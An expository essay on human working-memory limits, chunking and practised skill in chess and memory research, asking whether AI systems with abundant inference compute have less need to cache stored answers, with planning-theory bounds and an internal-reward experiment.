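# Working-Memory Limits, Expert Skill and Whether AI Systems Face the Same Pressure

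## Working memory, stored skill and the argument in brief

Human experts rely heavily on stored patterns and practised routines. A chess master often sees within seconds a good move that a beginner misses after minutes of calculation. One explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once and reason slowly, and stored skill makes up for both limits. If that is right, a machine without those limits might have less use for stored skill, and we might learn little about how it works from studying human experts.

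Chess players have ratings on a common scale, which makes the gap between expert and beginner easy to measure. In *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024) gave 58 players eleven puzzles on a real board, with up to two and a half minutes to find the forced checkmate in each. On the puzzles of medium difficulty, the strongest group took 29 seconds on average and solved 98.5 per cent, while the novices took almost two minutes and solved 28.6 per cent. The strongest group began at a rating of 1850, so it included good club players as well as masters. The gap in accuracy seems more robust than the gap in speed. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) used problems easy enough for both groups. Experts found the best move 93 per cent of the time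 and novices 52 per cent, but the difference in time, 29 seconds against 42, was not statistically significant.

### The basic terms

Working memory is the small store in which a mind holds and manipulates what it is thinking about. A beginner working out a line of play has to keep the imagined position there, along with the opponent's likely reply and the answer to it.

A chunk is a group of items that long-term memory holds as one familiar unit, so it takes only one place in working memory. *Visual chunking as a strategy for spatial thinking in STEM* (Stieff, Werner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two kings, a bishop and a knight near the corner of a chessboard. A novice may store four pieces and their squares, while an expert stores a single unit, the "bishop-and-knight mate", along with some knowledge of how to bring it about or avoid it. Experts hold roughly as many units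 as novices do, but each unit contains more.

Automatization is the process by which practice makes a task fast and nearly free of attention. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes an early account of it from Bryan and Harter's work on telegraph operators, who automated letters first, then words, then phrases. The opposite of automatization is deliberation, working out an answer step by step when it is needed.

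Experts deliberate too. Vidulich and Tsang compared games that twenty grandmasters played at about three minutes a move with games between the same opponents at about seven and a half seconds a move. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss nearly doubled in the fast games, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move. If the players had relied almost entirely on stored patterns, having less time to think should have hurt their play much less. The question is therefore why experts rely on stored skill as much as they do, given that they also calculate when they have time.

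The last term, caching, comes from computing and means storing the result of earlier thought or learning and reusing it instead of working it out again. Some researchers call this amortization. Chunks and automatized routines are both caches in this broad sense. A cache saves effort, but it can also preserve a mistake. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the story of a man who heard from a neighbour that you remove a chimney by knocking out the fireplace and letting the bricks drop one level at a time. Years later the man acted on the idea without examining it, and it went badly.

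### Seven items or four

The classic estimate of the size of working memory comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items. Miller asked whether the limit is on the amount of information or the number of items. Information theory measures content in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, a person who can repeat seven digits (about 23 bits) should manage only two or three such words. In experiments by Hayes, people managed about five. They could also repeat about nine binary digits, which carry only nine bits in all. From binary digits to words, the information per item rose tenfold, but the number of items they could repeat fell only from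 nine to five. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, more or less regardless of what each one contains.

A person can remember more by building bigger chunks. Sidney Smith tested this on himself. He learned to divide strings of binary digits into threes and to give each three a name from 0 to 7, so that 101000100111001110 becomes 504716. He could already repeat 12 digits from 0 to 7, and after enough drill he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups, he reached about 40. Volunteers who had studied the schemes for only five or ten minutes improved by less than their spans for the renamed digits predicted. Miller argued that the renaming has to become almost automatic, because otherwise people lose part of the next group while they are still translating the last.

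Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the capacity at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. The two estimates differ mainly because they come from different conditions. In an ordinary memory test, people can silently repeat the items and group neighbouring ones, so seven recalled digits may be three or four groups. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs", whose twelve letters take up only four places for a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. He therefore looked for experiments that prevented repetition or grouping, for instance by making people say one word over and over while they took in the list, or by showing them more than they had time to regroup. In later work by Chen and Cowan, which *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews, people who were kept from repeating the items silently recalled about three chunks, whether each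 chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

Miller himself suspected that the recurrence of seven across different experiments was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The figure of four is also disputed. Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, had twelve people reconstruct chess positions from memory and found that they mostly used no more than three chunks, although a master's largest chunk could contain fifteen pieces. The limit also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits, four to five for colours and only one or two for shaded cubes. Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed number of places and think instead that items fade unless people rehearse them. The exact figure hardly matters for the argument about AI, because all these estimates are small and none of the experts got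 round the limit by having more places than other people.

### Deliberate and automatic chunking

Psychologists use the word "chunking" for two different processes, often without saying which they mean. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) distinguish them in *What's in a Name?*. Deliberate chunking is a conscious strategy for remembering something. Someone faced with 0000011110010011 might convert it to the decimal number 1939 and remember it as the year the Second World War began. Automatic chunking happens continuously and without intention, as long-term memory picks up groups of things that tend to occur together. Gobet and colleagues think people acquire their first language and most kinds of expertise mainly through automatic chunking.

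Deliberate chunking is plainly a response to limited working memory, since nobody would bother to recode a string they could hold as it stood. It is less clear whether automatic chunking has the same cause. Tosatto, Fagot and colleagues (2024), in *Chunking as a function of sequence length*, trained seventeen baboons to touch a red circle as it jumped between four places on a screen, in the same order two thousand times. The pauses between touches showed how each animal divided up the sequence. The average chunk grew from 2.1 touches to 3.1, while the average response time fell from 430 to 340 milliseconds. The baboons formed chunks even though the screen always showed the next target, so they did not have to remember anything to get their reward. This suggests that some chunking would happen even in a mind with room to spare, though it leaves open whether a mind that was already fast would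 gain much from it.

### Training and inference

The comparison with AI depends on the difference between the computation used to train a neural network and the computation used to run it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure runs the network on examples or practice games and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the results. Developers usually leave the weights alone afterwards, and the skill stored in them is available at once whenever someone runs the program. Training is the nearest equivalent to a person's years of practice, but it can include far more practice than fits in a human life. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, trained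 on many human lifetimes of simulated play.

Inference compute is the computation an AI system uses when it runs its trained network to answer or act. The amount can vary while the weights stay the same. A chess program can examine a thousand continuations or a million before it moves. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, can produce a few lines of working or many pages. It can also attempt one problem many times so that a user or another program can pick the best attempt. This extra work doesn't change the weights, so the system has to repeat it if the same problem comes up again, unless someone has stored the result.

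A person can think for longer too, but only with one brain running at one speed, while a company can rent more chips to get more from its AI system. The contrast is imperfect because each step of fresh computation in a reasoning model passes through the trained weights. More inference compute therefore means more use of stored skill as well as more deliberation.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

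1. The capacity of human working memory and the speed of human deliberation are nearly fixed.
2. Human experts cache largely because of these limits.
3. Some AI systems can raise their inference compute at will.
4. Such systems therefore face less pressure to cache.
5. Human expertise is therefore a poor guide to how capable AI systems will work.

Griffiths comes closest to this line of reasoning. He notes that each person has a single brain with fixed processing power, while engineers can give a machine more. He uses this limit to explain several habits of human thought, including splitting problems into subgoals and reusing partial solutions. He argues that a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal without needing subgoals. He expects AI systems that escape human limits to lack some of the traits we associate with human intelligence. *Less is More* (2025)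 traces the limits to energy, which restricts how much the brain can process at once and how fast its neurons work. It contrasts this with language models that can synthesise thousands of texts.

Step 2 makes a causal claim, which has less support. Yudkowsky bases his argument on the speed of neurons. They fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred operations in a row before it must produce a quick response. Looking up a stored answer is an obvious way to stay within that limit, and he calls it "a good guess" that most human cognition works like this. His argument doesn't depend on working memory being small. A mind with the same slow neurons but room for a hundred items in working memory would still have reason to store and reuse answers, so the two limits in step 1 need separate tests.

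Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) offer a different reason in *Intuition in chess*. They say chess players rely on intuition because there are far too many possible continuations for a human to search. No computer can search them all either. If intuition is the answer to a problem too large to search completely, machines need some form of it too.

The argument matters outside chess because minds may cache more than skills. Caching may also be how an agent comes to want for its own sake something it first wanted as a means to something else. If so, whether AI systems face the same pressure to cache bears on what capable systems will come to want.

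Each of the main rival views disagrees with a particular step of the argument. The first rejects step 2, holding that stored knowledge improves judgement whatever the mind's capacity, and that experts would go on accumulating it even if they could think much faster. Chassy and colleagues supply some evidence for this view. They showed 63 strong chess players, from candidate masters to the world elite, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better. Differences in skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the players' errors. Nobody had time for much analysis, so the better players must have been drawing on better stored knowledge. But the five-second limit also created the shortage of thinking time that step 2 describes, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the advantage would survive unlimited deliberation.

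A second rival view is that the human limits matter but step 4 is wrong, because computation always uses resources, in machines as in people. One of Griffiths's own examples can be used to support this view. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns and need around 50 moves. A vast computation found the shortest solutions, which take at most 20 moves, and Griffiths describes them as sitting in "a gigantic lookup table". In this case, abundant computation went together with far more caching than any human solver could manage.

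The third view accepts most of the argument but qualifies step 3. AI systems have their own limits on how much text they can consider at once and how quickly they can produce an answer, and a system that reaches those limits may face something like the human pressure.

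## How chunking and practice make up for human limits

The best evidence for the claim that experts cache because of their limits comes from research on memory. Experts can keep far more material from their own field in mind than the few places in working memory should allow. The psychologists Chase and Ericsson give the example of telegraph operators who could fall fifteen to twenty words behind a Morse signal and still take it down. Expert mental calculators usually have a digit span two or three times the normal one. Either these experts have more working memory than other people or they use the same amount better, and experiments with chess players can show which.

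### Chess positions seen for five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He was somewhat surprised to find that masters thought of better moves than weaker players without looking further ahead or considering more moves. He then showed players a position for a few seconds and had them set it up again from memory. His masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces correctly. *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) reports that weaker players placed only about half.

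In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with one master, one strong club player and one beginner. Each looked for five seconds at middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces. After the first look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces were shuffled at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A master with more places in working memory should have remembered more of the shuffled boards too, so Chase and Simon inferred that he had the same few places as everyone else but put a larger chunk in each.

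In a further test he recognised four of nine positions from published games, but he recalled those hardly better than the other five (83 per cent against 79), so he was not simply remembering whole games. Over three-quarters of his chunks belonged to three commonplace types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

A player whose working memory has four places can remember four pieces of a 24-piece chess position by putting one piece in each place. Chunks of two pieces raise the total to eight, chunks of four raise it to 16, and chunks of six cover the whole position. The first three totals happen to match the scores of the beginner, the club player and the master.

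The chunks that Chase and Simon measured did not match the theory. They assumed that a player who paused for more than two seconds between pieces was starting a new chunk. By that measure, the master's chunks averaged only 2.5 pieces and the beginner's 1.9. The master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against the beginner's 5.3, although under the theory the numbers should have been equal. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have linked some chunks or worked out where some pieces had to be.

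The physical chess set seems to have been part of the problem, because a hand can pick up only a few pieces at a time and a player recalling a large chunk may have had to pause partway through. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) therefore tested 26 players on a computer. The masters recalled 92 per cent of the pieces, and the weakest group, who were still good club players, recalled 32 per cent. The two groups differed by less than one in the number of chunks, but the masters' largest chunk averaged almost 17 pieces. Players recalled about four units from a real position, counting each piece placed singly as one unit. When Gobet and Clarkson tested the same people with both methods, the masters' largest chunks were about twice as big on the screen as on a physical board.

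The result with shuffled boards also needed a small correction, because masters do recall slightly more of them than weaker players. The difference is too small to show up in most single experiments, and Simon and Gobet say that a new experiment and a pooled analysis settled the matter only in about 1996. Gobet and Waters found that masters keep this advantage even when the pieces, as well as their positions, are chosen at random. This supports the chunking theory, since a random board will contain a few familiar groupings by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

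To recognise so much at a glance, a master must have stored many patterns. In 1973 Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program that rebuilt positions from stored chunks, and extrapolated from its performance that expertise would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that 2,500 might be enough if one chunk could stand for the same formation anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon answer that players recall positions less well when an experimenter reflects them or shifts the pieces by a few squares. If a chunk applied anywhere on the board, these changes should have made no difference.

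Some of what chess masters store is more abstract than a group of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by Lane and Chang, who argue that familiar patterns cannot fully explain the masters' advantage. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour square as several pawns. Two positions can both have a bad bishop and look nothing alike. An expert who recognises one still saves effort by drawing on long-term memory, but counting familiar configurations would not capture this feature.

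Comparisons between masters and beginners also leave open whether practice made the difference or whether people with unusual memories become masters. For *In Search of Templates*, Gobet and Jackson (2001) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise chess positions. Over fifteen sessions, their recall improved and their chunks grew, quickly at first and then more slowly. The study had only two participants, but both started as ordinary beginners.

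### Seventy-nine digits

A study that followed one person from the start shows the same thing more dramatically. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) describe training a volunteer, SF, who could at first repeat seven digits, like most people. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he reached 38 after about six months of practice and 70 a year later. After more than 230 hours in the laboratory, he could repeat 79.

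SF did this by turning groups of digits into things he already knew, such as running times and ages. He could read 3492, for example, as a mile time of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. He also learned a fixed arrangement of places for the groups, so that he could find them again in order. Psychologists call this a retrieval structure. The ancient trick of imagining the items on a list at successive points along a familiar route works the same way.

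When the experimenters switched him from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. If practice had enlarged his working memory, he should have remembered more letters too. Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, notes that this is typical, and that a retrieval structure built for one kind of material does not help with another when items are presented rapidly. A second volunteer, DD, trained in much the same way. Simon and Gobet say that both men could eventually memorise lists of 80 or more digits heard at one per second.

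Chunking alone cannot explain this feat. Even in groups of four, 79 digits make twenty groups, several times more than any estimate of working memory capacity. SF must have been storing most of the list in long-term memory as he heard it. The original chunking theory did not allow for this, because it assumed that people take about eight seconds to learn a new chunk.

### Storing new material within seconds

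In 1976 Neil Charness gave chess players another task to do between seeing a position and rebuilding it. If they were holding the position in working memory, the second task should have pushed much of it out, but it had little effect on their recall. The players must have stored some of the position in long-term memory within a few seconds.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, revised the theory to explain how. They proposed that chunks that recur often enough develop into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns that are always on the same squares in a certain opening, and slots for details that vary. Building a template takes as long as any other learning, but once a player has it, recognising the type of position brings the core to mind at once, and the player can fill the slots within seconds.

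They showed players from good club level to grandmaster up to five positions in succession, for five seconds each. Recall fell as the number of boards rose, but the experts still remembered more pieces than the original theory allowed. One master then trained and gradually worked up to nine boards with better than 70 per cent average accuracy, replacing as many as 160 pieces correctly. Other players had trouble with four or five boards. The master's 160 pieces would make forty chunks of four pieces each. Storing each board as a single template would reduce that to nine items, which is still too many for working memory, and Gobet reports that the master also used a mnemonic technique to keep the boards apart.

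Template theory therefore keeps the capacity of working memory fixed, at about three visual items instead of the seven Chase and Simon had supposed. In the theory, practice adds only to long-term memory. Results from CHREST, a computer program built on the theory, suggest that this is enough for recall close to a master's. Simon and Gobet report that after learning patterns from databases of games, CHREST recalled 85 per cent of a position, against about 90 per cent for masters. It needed a network of 300,000 nodes, which may mean that older estimates of how many patterns a master stores were too low.

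Templates may help with calculation too. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet suggests that a player can use them to store the results of analysis quickly and to think about types of position as well as single moves. Templates may also fill in detail that fades from the imagined board. On this view, an expert's stored knowledge makes some deliberation unnecessary and also makes longer deliberation possible.

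Ericsson and Kintsch proposed a more radical revision in 1995, which they called long-term working memory. They think that experts in many fields develop retrieval structures like SF's. An expert can then store new material in long-term memory almost as it arrives, keeping only the cues for finding it in working memory. They apply this to doctors, a waiter who remembered long orders, mental calculators and even ordinary readers. For chess, they propose a structure that corresponds to the 64 squares of the board. If they are right, an expert at work has no fixed working-memory capacity in practice, because a few cues can give access to a large amount of stored material.

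Gobet, who developed the rival template theory, objects that such a structure would let masters remember more than they do. A store with a place for every square should hold any position if the player has time to fill it. Yet masters recall no more than 70 per cent of a shuffled board after studying it for a minute, and no more than about 60 per cent when an experimenter dictates the pieces at one every two seconds. Gobet also cites an experiment in which Pertti Saariluoma dictated fifteen moves by each side and then asked players where the pieces stood. Masters got more than 90 per cent right when the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. When the moves could break the rules, the masters' score dropped to around 20 per cent, barely better than that of weak players. A square-by-square record should store illegal moves as easily as legal ones, but a player who relies on familiar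 patterns would struggle, since illegal moves soon produce positions unlike any the player has seen.

This seems like a strong objection to the chess version of the theory, though much of the rest is unaffected. Gobet accepts that experts store material faster than older theories allowed, and that people like SF, who deliberately set out to improve their memories, use retrieval structures.

The disagreement matters for the argument about AI. According to template theory, an expert still has only about three places in working memory and needs large familiar units to fill them. According to Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, an expert has largely escaped this limit within one field. If so, a small working memory might explain why people had to build up stored skill, but not why they go on relying on it. In both theories, the extra room comes from long practice and is of little use outside that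 field.

### Practice and speed

Stored skill also makes up for slowness. In 1977 Shiffrin and Schneider distinguished controlled from automatic processing, and psychologists still use the distinction. Controlled processing is slow, takes attention and handles only a little at a time, but people can apply it to a new task immediately. Automatic processing, the result of automatization, develops only through long practice.

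In their experiments, people held a few characters in mind and said whether any of them appeared on a screen. In one version, a character that was a target on one trial never had to be ignored on another. In the other version, it sometimes did. When targets changed in this way, each extra character in mind slowed people down, and practice did little to help. When targets stayed consistent, practice almost eliminated the slowdown.

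*A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity* describes an experiment that connects this gain to working memory. The experimenter inserted a distracting task between the characters and the test to stop people from repeating the characters to themselves. With practice on consistent targets, the effect of the distraction shrank in step with the effect of extra characters. People who had automatized the search apparently no longer needed to hold the characters in working memory.

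Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains this by proposing that each time a person does a task, memory stores a separate record of it, called an instance. When the same problem comes up again, the person starts to work out the answer while memory starts to retrieve earlier answers, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. In one of Logan's tasks, alphabet arithmetic, people judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. At first they count through the alphabet, but after enough practice they remember the answers.

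On this theory the counting need not get any faster. Recall gets faster because the first stored instance to be retrieved sets the recall time, and the fastest of many retrievals is usually quicker than the fastest of a few. If *S*(*t*) is the chance that one instance is still unretrieved after time *t*, the chance that all *n* instances are still unretrieved is *S*(*t*)^*n*. Logan's theory requires retrieval times to follow a Weibull distribution, for which *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*b*)^*k*), where *b* sets the typical time and *k* sets the shape of the curve. With *n* instances this becomes exp(−*n*(*t*/*b*)^*k*), which is the same curve with every time divided by *n*^(1/*k*). If *k* is 2, four times as much practice halves the average recall time, and halving it again takes another fourfold increase. Psychologists usually find this pattern of large early gains followed by ever smaller ones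 when they plot speed against practice.

The faster someone can work out an answer, the more practice it takes for recall to match that speed. Suppose that counting takes two seconds, recall from a single instance takes four seconds on average, and *k* is 2. Recall then matches counting after four instances. If the person counts ten times as fast, in a fifth of a second, recall needs 400 instances to match it, a hundred times as many. The argument about AI depends on this point, that a system that can work out answers quickly has less use for remembered ones. It would still store them, though, because on Logan's account memory records each occasion whether or not recalling it is ever faster than working out the answer.

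Logan's theory has not held up in every detail. Rickard (1997) gave people made-up arithmetic problems and found that they had switched entirely to memory by about the sixtieth time they saw each one, and that their learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised. Both findings fit the idea that practice replaces calculation with recall. But Logan's theory predicts a single smooth curve for response times, and Rickard found one curve while people were calculating and another once they were remembering. He concluded that the results counted against a race between calculation and memory, and proposed a different theory based on limits of attention. If people have to choose between calculating and remembering, faster calculation should still make them calculate more often, but my hundredfold figure would no longer follow.

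Psychologists have also extended the instance theory to reading and typing, and *Motor control for instance* extends it to movements such as reaching and placing the feet. In these cases it is harder to say what slow calculation the stored instances have replaced, since few people learned to stand up, for example, by first working out how.

### Shortcuts as the best use of limited computation

The experiments on memory and speed suggest more generally that if thinking takes time and effort, a good mind should not always look for the best answer, because the improvement may not be worth the extra thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this principle into a method for explaining how people think. A researcher describes the problem a person faces, lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, and works out which strategy would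 give the best results once that time and effort are taken into account. The researcher then checks whether people behave that way.

In simplified form, the best strategy *h* is the one that maximises

E[value of the result of *h*] − E[cost of carrying out *h*]

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes, how much of the mind it occupies and what else the person could have done with that time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least five dollars and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five. One of those might have been better, but finding out has a price.

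The same sum applies to caching. Suppose a right answer earns ten points and each second spent loses *c* points. Recalling a stored answer takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, while working it out takes ten seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. Recall is then worth 8 − *c* on average and calculation 9.5 − 10*c*, so recall is better whenever *c* is above one sixth. Below that, calculation is better, which fits the argument about AI. But if practice has made the stored answer right 95 per cent of the time as well, recall is better for any *c* above zero. Plentiful computation therefore removes the reason to use a stored answer only when working it out afresh is more likely to give the right one.

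Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, development and learning have already found good strategies for most situations, so a person can usually apply a simple rule instead of doing such sums in their head, which would itself take a lot of mental effort. They also say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal. In some simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires, which is hard to explain as a way to save time.

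The method has a weakness as evidence that limits cause caching. When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths advise the researcher to revise the assumptions about the task or the mind's limits. That is a sensible way to build a model, but a researcher with enough freedom to choose the limits can make many habits look like the best response to them. A good fit shows that a small working memory or slow deliberation could have produced a shortcut. To test whether it did, experimenters have to increase the load on memory or reduce the time available and see whether people rely on the shortcut more.

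## The case that AI with ample computation needs less caching

Griffiths makes the fullest case that ample computation reduces the need for stored answers. He starts from three human limits. Life is short, so nobody can learn from more than about a million hours of experience. Each person has a single brain. People cannot copy what one brain has learned into another.

He derives a feature of human intelligence from each limit. People have little experience, so they need strong expectations about the world to learn from a few examples. Because they cannot copy knowledge directly, they teach, use language and build a culture over generations. He attributes subgoals and the reuse of old solutions to limited computation, the limit that matters most here.

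Machines can escape all three limits. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which Griffiths equates with more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can also copy what one system has learned straight into another. Griffiths treats this as another difference between machines and people, but it complicates the argument that machines need less caching. If one copy of a program learns a skill and a million copies can use it, little training is needed per copy, which is a reason for machines to store more.

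### Subgoals as a sign of limited computation

Early AI researchers modelled their programs on human problem-solving and made subgoals central to them. Subgoals are the intermediate targets that people set on the way to a final goal. Griffiths thinks intelligence in general doesn't require them. A subgoal is similar to a cache. A chess player who tries to control the centre relies on an earlier judgement that this tends to help, instead of working out exactly how it will lead to a win in the current game.

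The Rubik's cube shows how much searching subgoals can save. There are 18 possible turns at each step, so a blind search for a 20-move solution might have to try about 10^25 sequences. Suppose a solver instead accepts a longer solution of about 50 moves, as the fastest people do, and divides it into ten stages of five moves, each with a known target. Each stage has fewer than two million possible sequences, so the solver has to try fewer than 20 million in total. Griffiths points out that a short booklet can hold a whole human method, including intermediate targets such as completing one side.

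Programs that find shortest solutions to the cube combine a search with tables much smaller than would be needed to store an answer for each of its roughly 43 quintillion positions. His phrase for the machine's solution, a "gigantic lookup table", can therefore mislead. The cube is weaker evidence than it seemed earlier that machines cache more than people, though these programs still use stored results.

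Griffiths's other example is Go. Expert players have said that recent programs' moves sometimes look alien because their purpose is hard to see. Griffiths finds this unsurprising, since a program chooses a move because it is likely to bring a small advantage many steps later, and there may be no intermediate goal that a human could name.

That explanation is plausible, but these programs do not plan to the end of the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, ran 1,600 simulations before each move, guided by a neural network. The network served as a policy network, which proposed promising moves without any search, and as a value network, which estimated how good a position was so that the program could stop a simulation early. A strange move might come from long calculation, from stored judgements that no human shares,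 or from both, so strange play alone is poor evidence that a program relies less on stored skill.

Griffiths still held the view in 2026, when he said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that a mind with unlimited resources would have no use for goals, since it could follow every choice through to its final consequences. He added that people, whose resources are finite, have to choose subgoals that are far enough away to achieve something but close enough to be much easier to plan for than the final goal.

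In *Humans*, a talk about intelligence and limited resources, Griffiths (2019) said that every realistic agent, including a computer, has limited computation, so infinite resources are an idealisation. But the amount of computation can differ enormously between agents. He said the chess champion Garry Kasparov could consider perhaps three moves a second, and put the computer Deep Blue at something like 100,000. The usual figure for Deep Blue is about 200 million positions a second. The view is therefore best read as the claim that the more computation an agent has, the less it needs subgoals and other stored aids.

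Griffiths also describes an exception, a space probe far from Earth. It would have little power and a slow radio link, and it would have to deal with whatever it found without waiting for instructions. He expects such a machine to share many characteristics with people. Most machines avoid this combination of limits because engineers can give them a narrower job, an outside power supply or more time.

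### How far lookahead can replace stored values

A standard result in planning theory makes the claim about degree precise. It concerns an agent that receives a reward after each action and tries to collect as much as it can over time, giving less weight to later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value.

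The agent looks *h* steps ahead, where *h* is its lookahead depth. To judge what happens after that, it uses stored values, which are estimates of how much reward it could still collect from the situation where each plan ends. It carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. If no stored value is wrong by more than ε, the agent's loss compared with perfect behaviour is at most

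2γ^*h* ε / (1 − γ)

Ko (2022) gave this bound in a lecture and credited it to a 2019 book by D. P. Bertsekas. The bound assumes that the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly and finds the best plan of length *h*.

The agent knows the first *h* rewards of each plan, so it can misjudge a plan only through the stored value at the end. That value lies *h* steps in the future, so its error counts for at most γ^*h* ε. At worst, the agent overrates a bad plan and underrates a good one by this amount each, which makes a single decision worse by up to 2γ^*h* ε. It could make the same mistake at every later step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2γ^*h* ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γ^*h* ε/(1 − γ).

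For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the loss is at most 18 when the agent looks one step ahead, about 7 at ten steps, and about 0.1 at fifty. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, perfect behaviour is worth at most 10, so the loss can never exceed 10 and the bound is informative only when the agent looks at least seven steps ahead. The quality of the stored values matters less as the agent looks further. An agent whose stored values are ten times worse can get the same guarantee by looking 22 more steps ahead.

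This result is the main mathematical support for less caching, since enough lookahead can make up for bad stored values to any desired degree. But the depth required depends heavily on how much the agent weights the distant future. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bound at fifty steps is still 121, and the agent would have to look more than 750 steps ahead to reduce it to 0.1.

Searching deeper also takes much more computation. If the agent has two options at each step, there are about a thousand sequences of ten actions and about 10^15 sequences of fifty. An agent that searches them all could look only ten steps further with a thousand times more computation, which would cut the bound by about two thirds when γ is 0.9. Practical programs do much better by skipping most of the sequences, but they usually rely on stored judgement to choose which ones to skip, as AlphaGo Zero did.

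*Learning When to Think* (2026) proves that if an agent decides how far ahead to look by weighing the benefit against the price of computation, a lower price never makes it look less far ahead. Suppose that looking ten steps ahead was worth the price before it fell. Compared with looking five steps ahead, it still brings the same extra benefit and now costs less, so the agent has no reason to drop to five. The proof assumes, however, that the agent's stored knowledge stays fixed. Developers can also use cheaper computation to train the system better, which improves its stored values. Retraining may change the benefit of each extra step, in which case the result need not hold.

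### An internal reward in place of planning

The bound concerns errors in stored values. A short planning horizon can also make it useful for an agent to have different beliefs or goals from those it would otherwise need. In an example from Griffiths's 2019 talk, someone making decisions about a twenty-year career who can plan only five years ahead does better by overestimating the chance that good things will happen.

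Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied the same idea as it applies to goals. AI researchers usually give an agent the same goal as its designer. Sorg and colleagues argue that a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory, computation or information, often serves the designer better with a different goal that suits its limits. They call the agent's own goal its internal reward. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer only wants it to win. Wins are rare and come only at the end of long games, so it might help to reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen as well.

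The first experiment used a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only on the left. There is always one worm, at the dead end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

The bird can see the whole grid. It learns from experience what its actions do, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. It has no stored values, so outcomes beyond that depth don't affect its choice. From the worst position, it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee reaching a worm. With a shorter lookahead, it sometimes finds no plan that leads to a worm. All its actions then look equally good, so it picks one at random.

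Sorg and colleagues then added a second reward, for actions that the bird had not taken recently from the same square. If the bird last took the action *c* steps ago, this reward is proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, so it is zero after one step, half the maximum after two and nine tenths after ten. This gives a bird that cannot foresee a meal a reason to explore systematically. For each lookahead depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the balance between the rewards for eating and for novelty that led the bird to eat the most worms over 10,000 steps. They then tested the best balance at each depth in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

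The added reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores its rewards and moves at random. It also made no difference at depths 8 and 9, because the bird could already foresee every meal and behaved perfectly without it. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal. At some of them, a bird with the added reward did at least as well as a bird without it that could look two steps further ahead.

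The added reward works much like a cache. Sorg and colleagues did a lot of computation beforehand to find a good balance, and the bird then used the result in place of planning it could not do. As the bird planned further ahead, the benefit of the stored result eventually fell to nothing, so the experiment comes close to directly demonstrating that ample computation makes caching unnecessary. The benefit did not fall steadily from the start, because the bird needed some ability to plan before it could use the reward at all.

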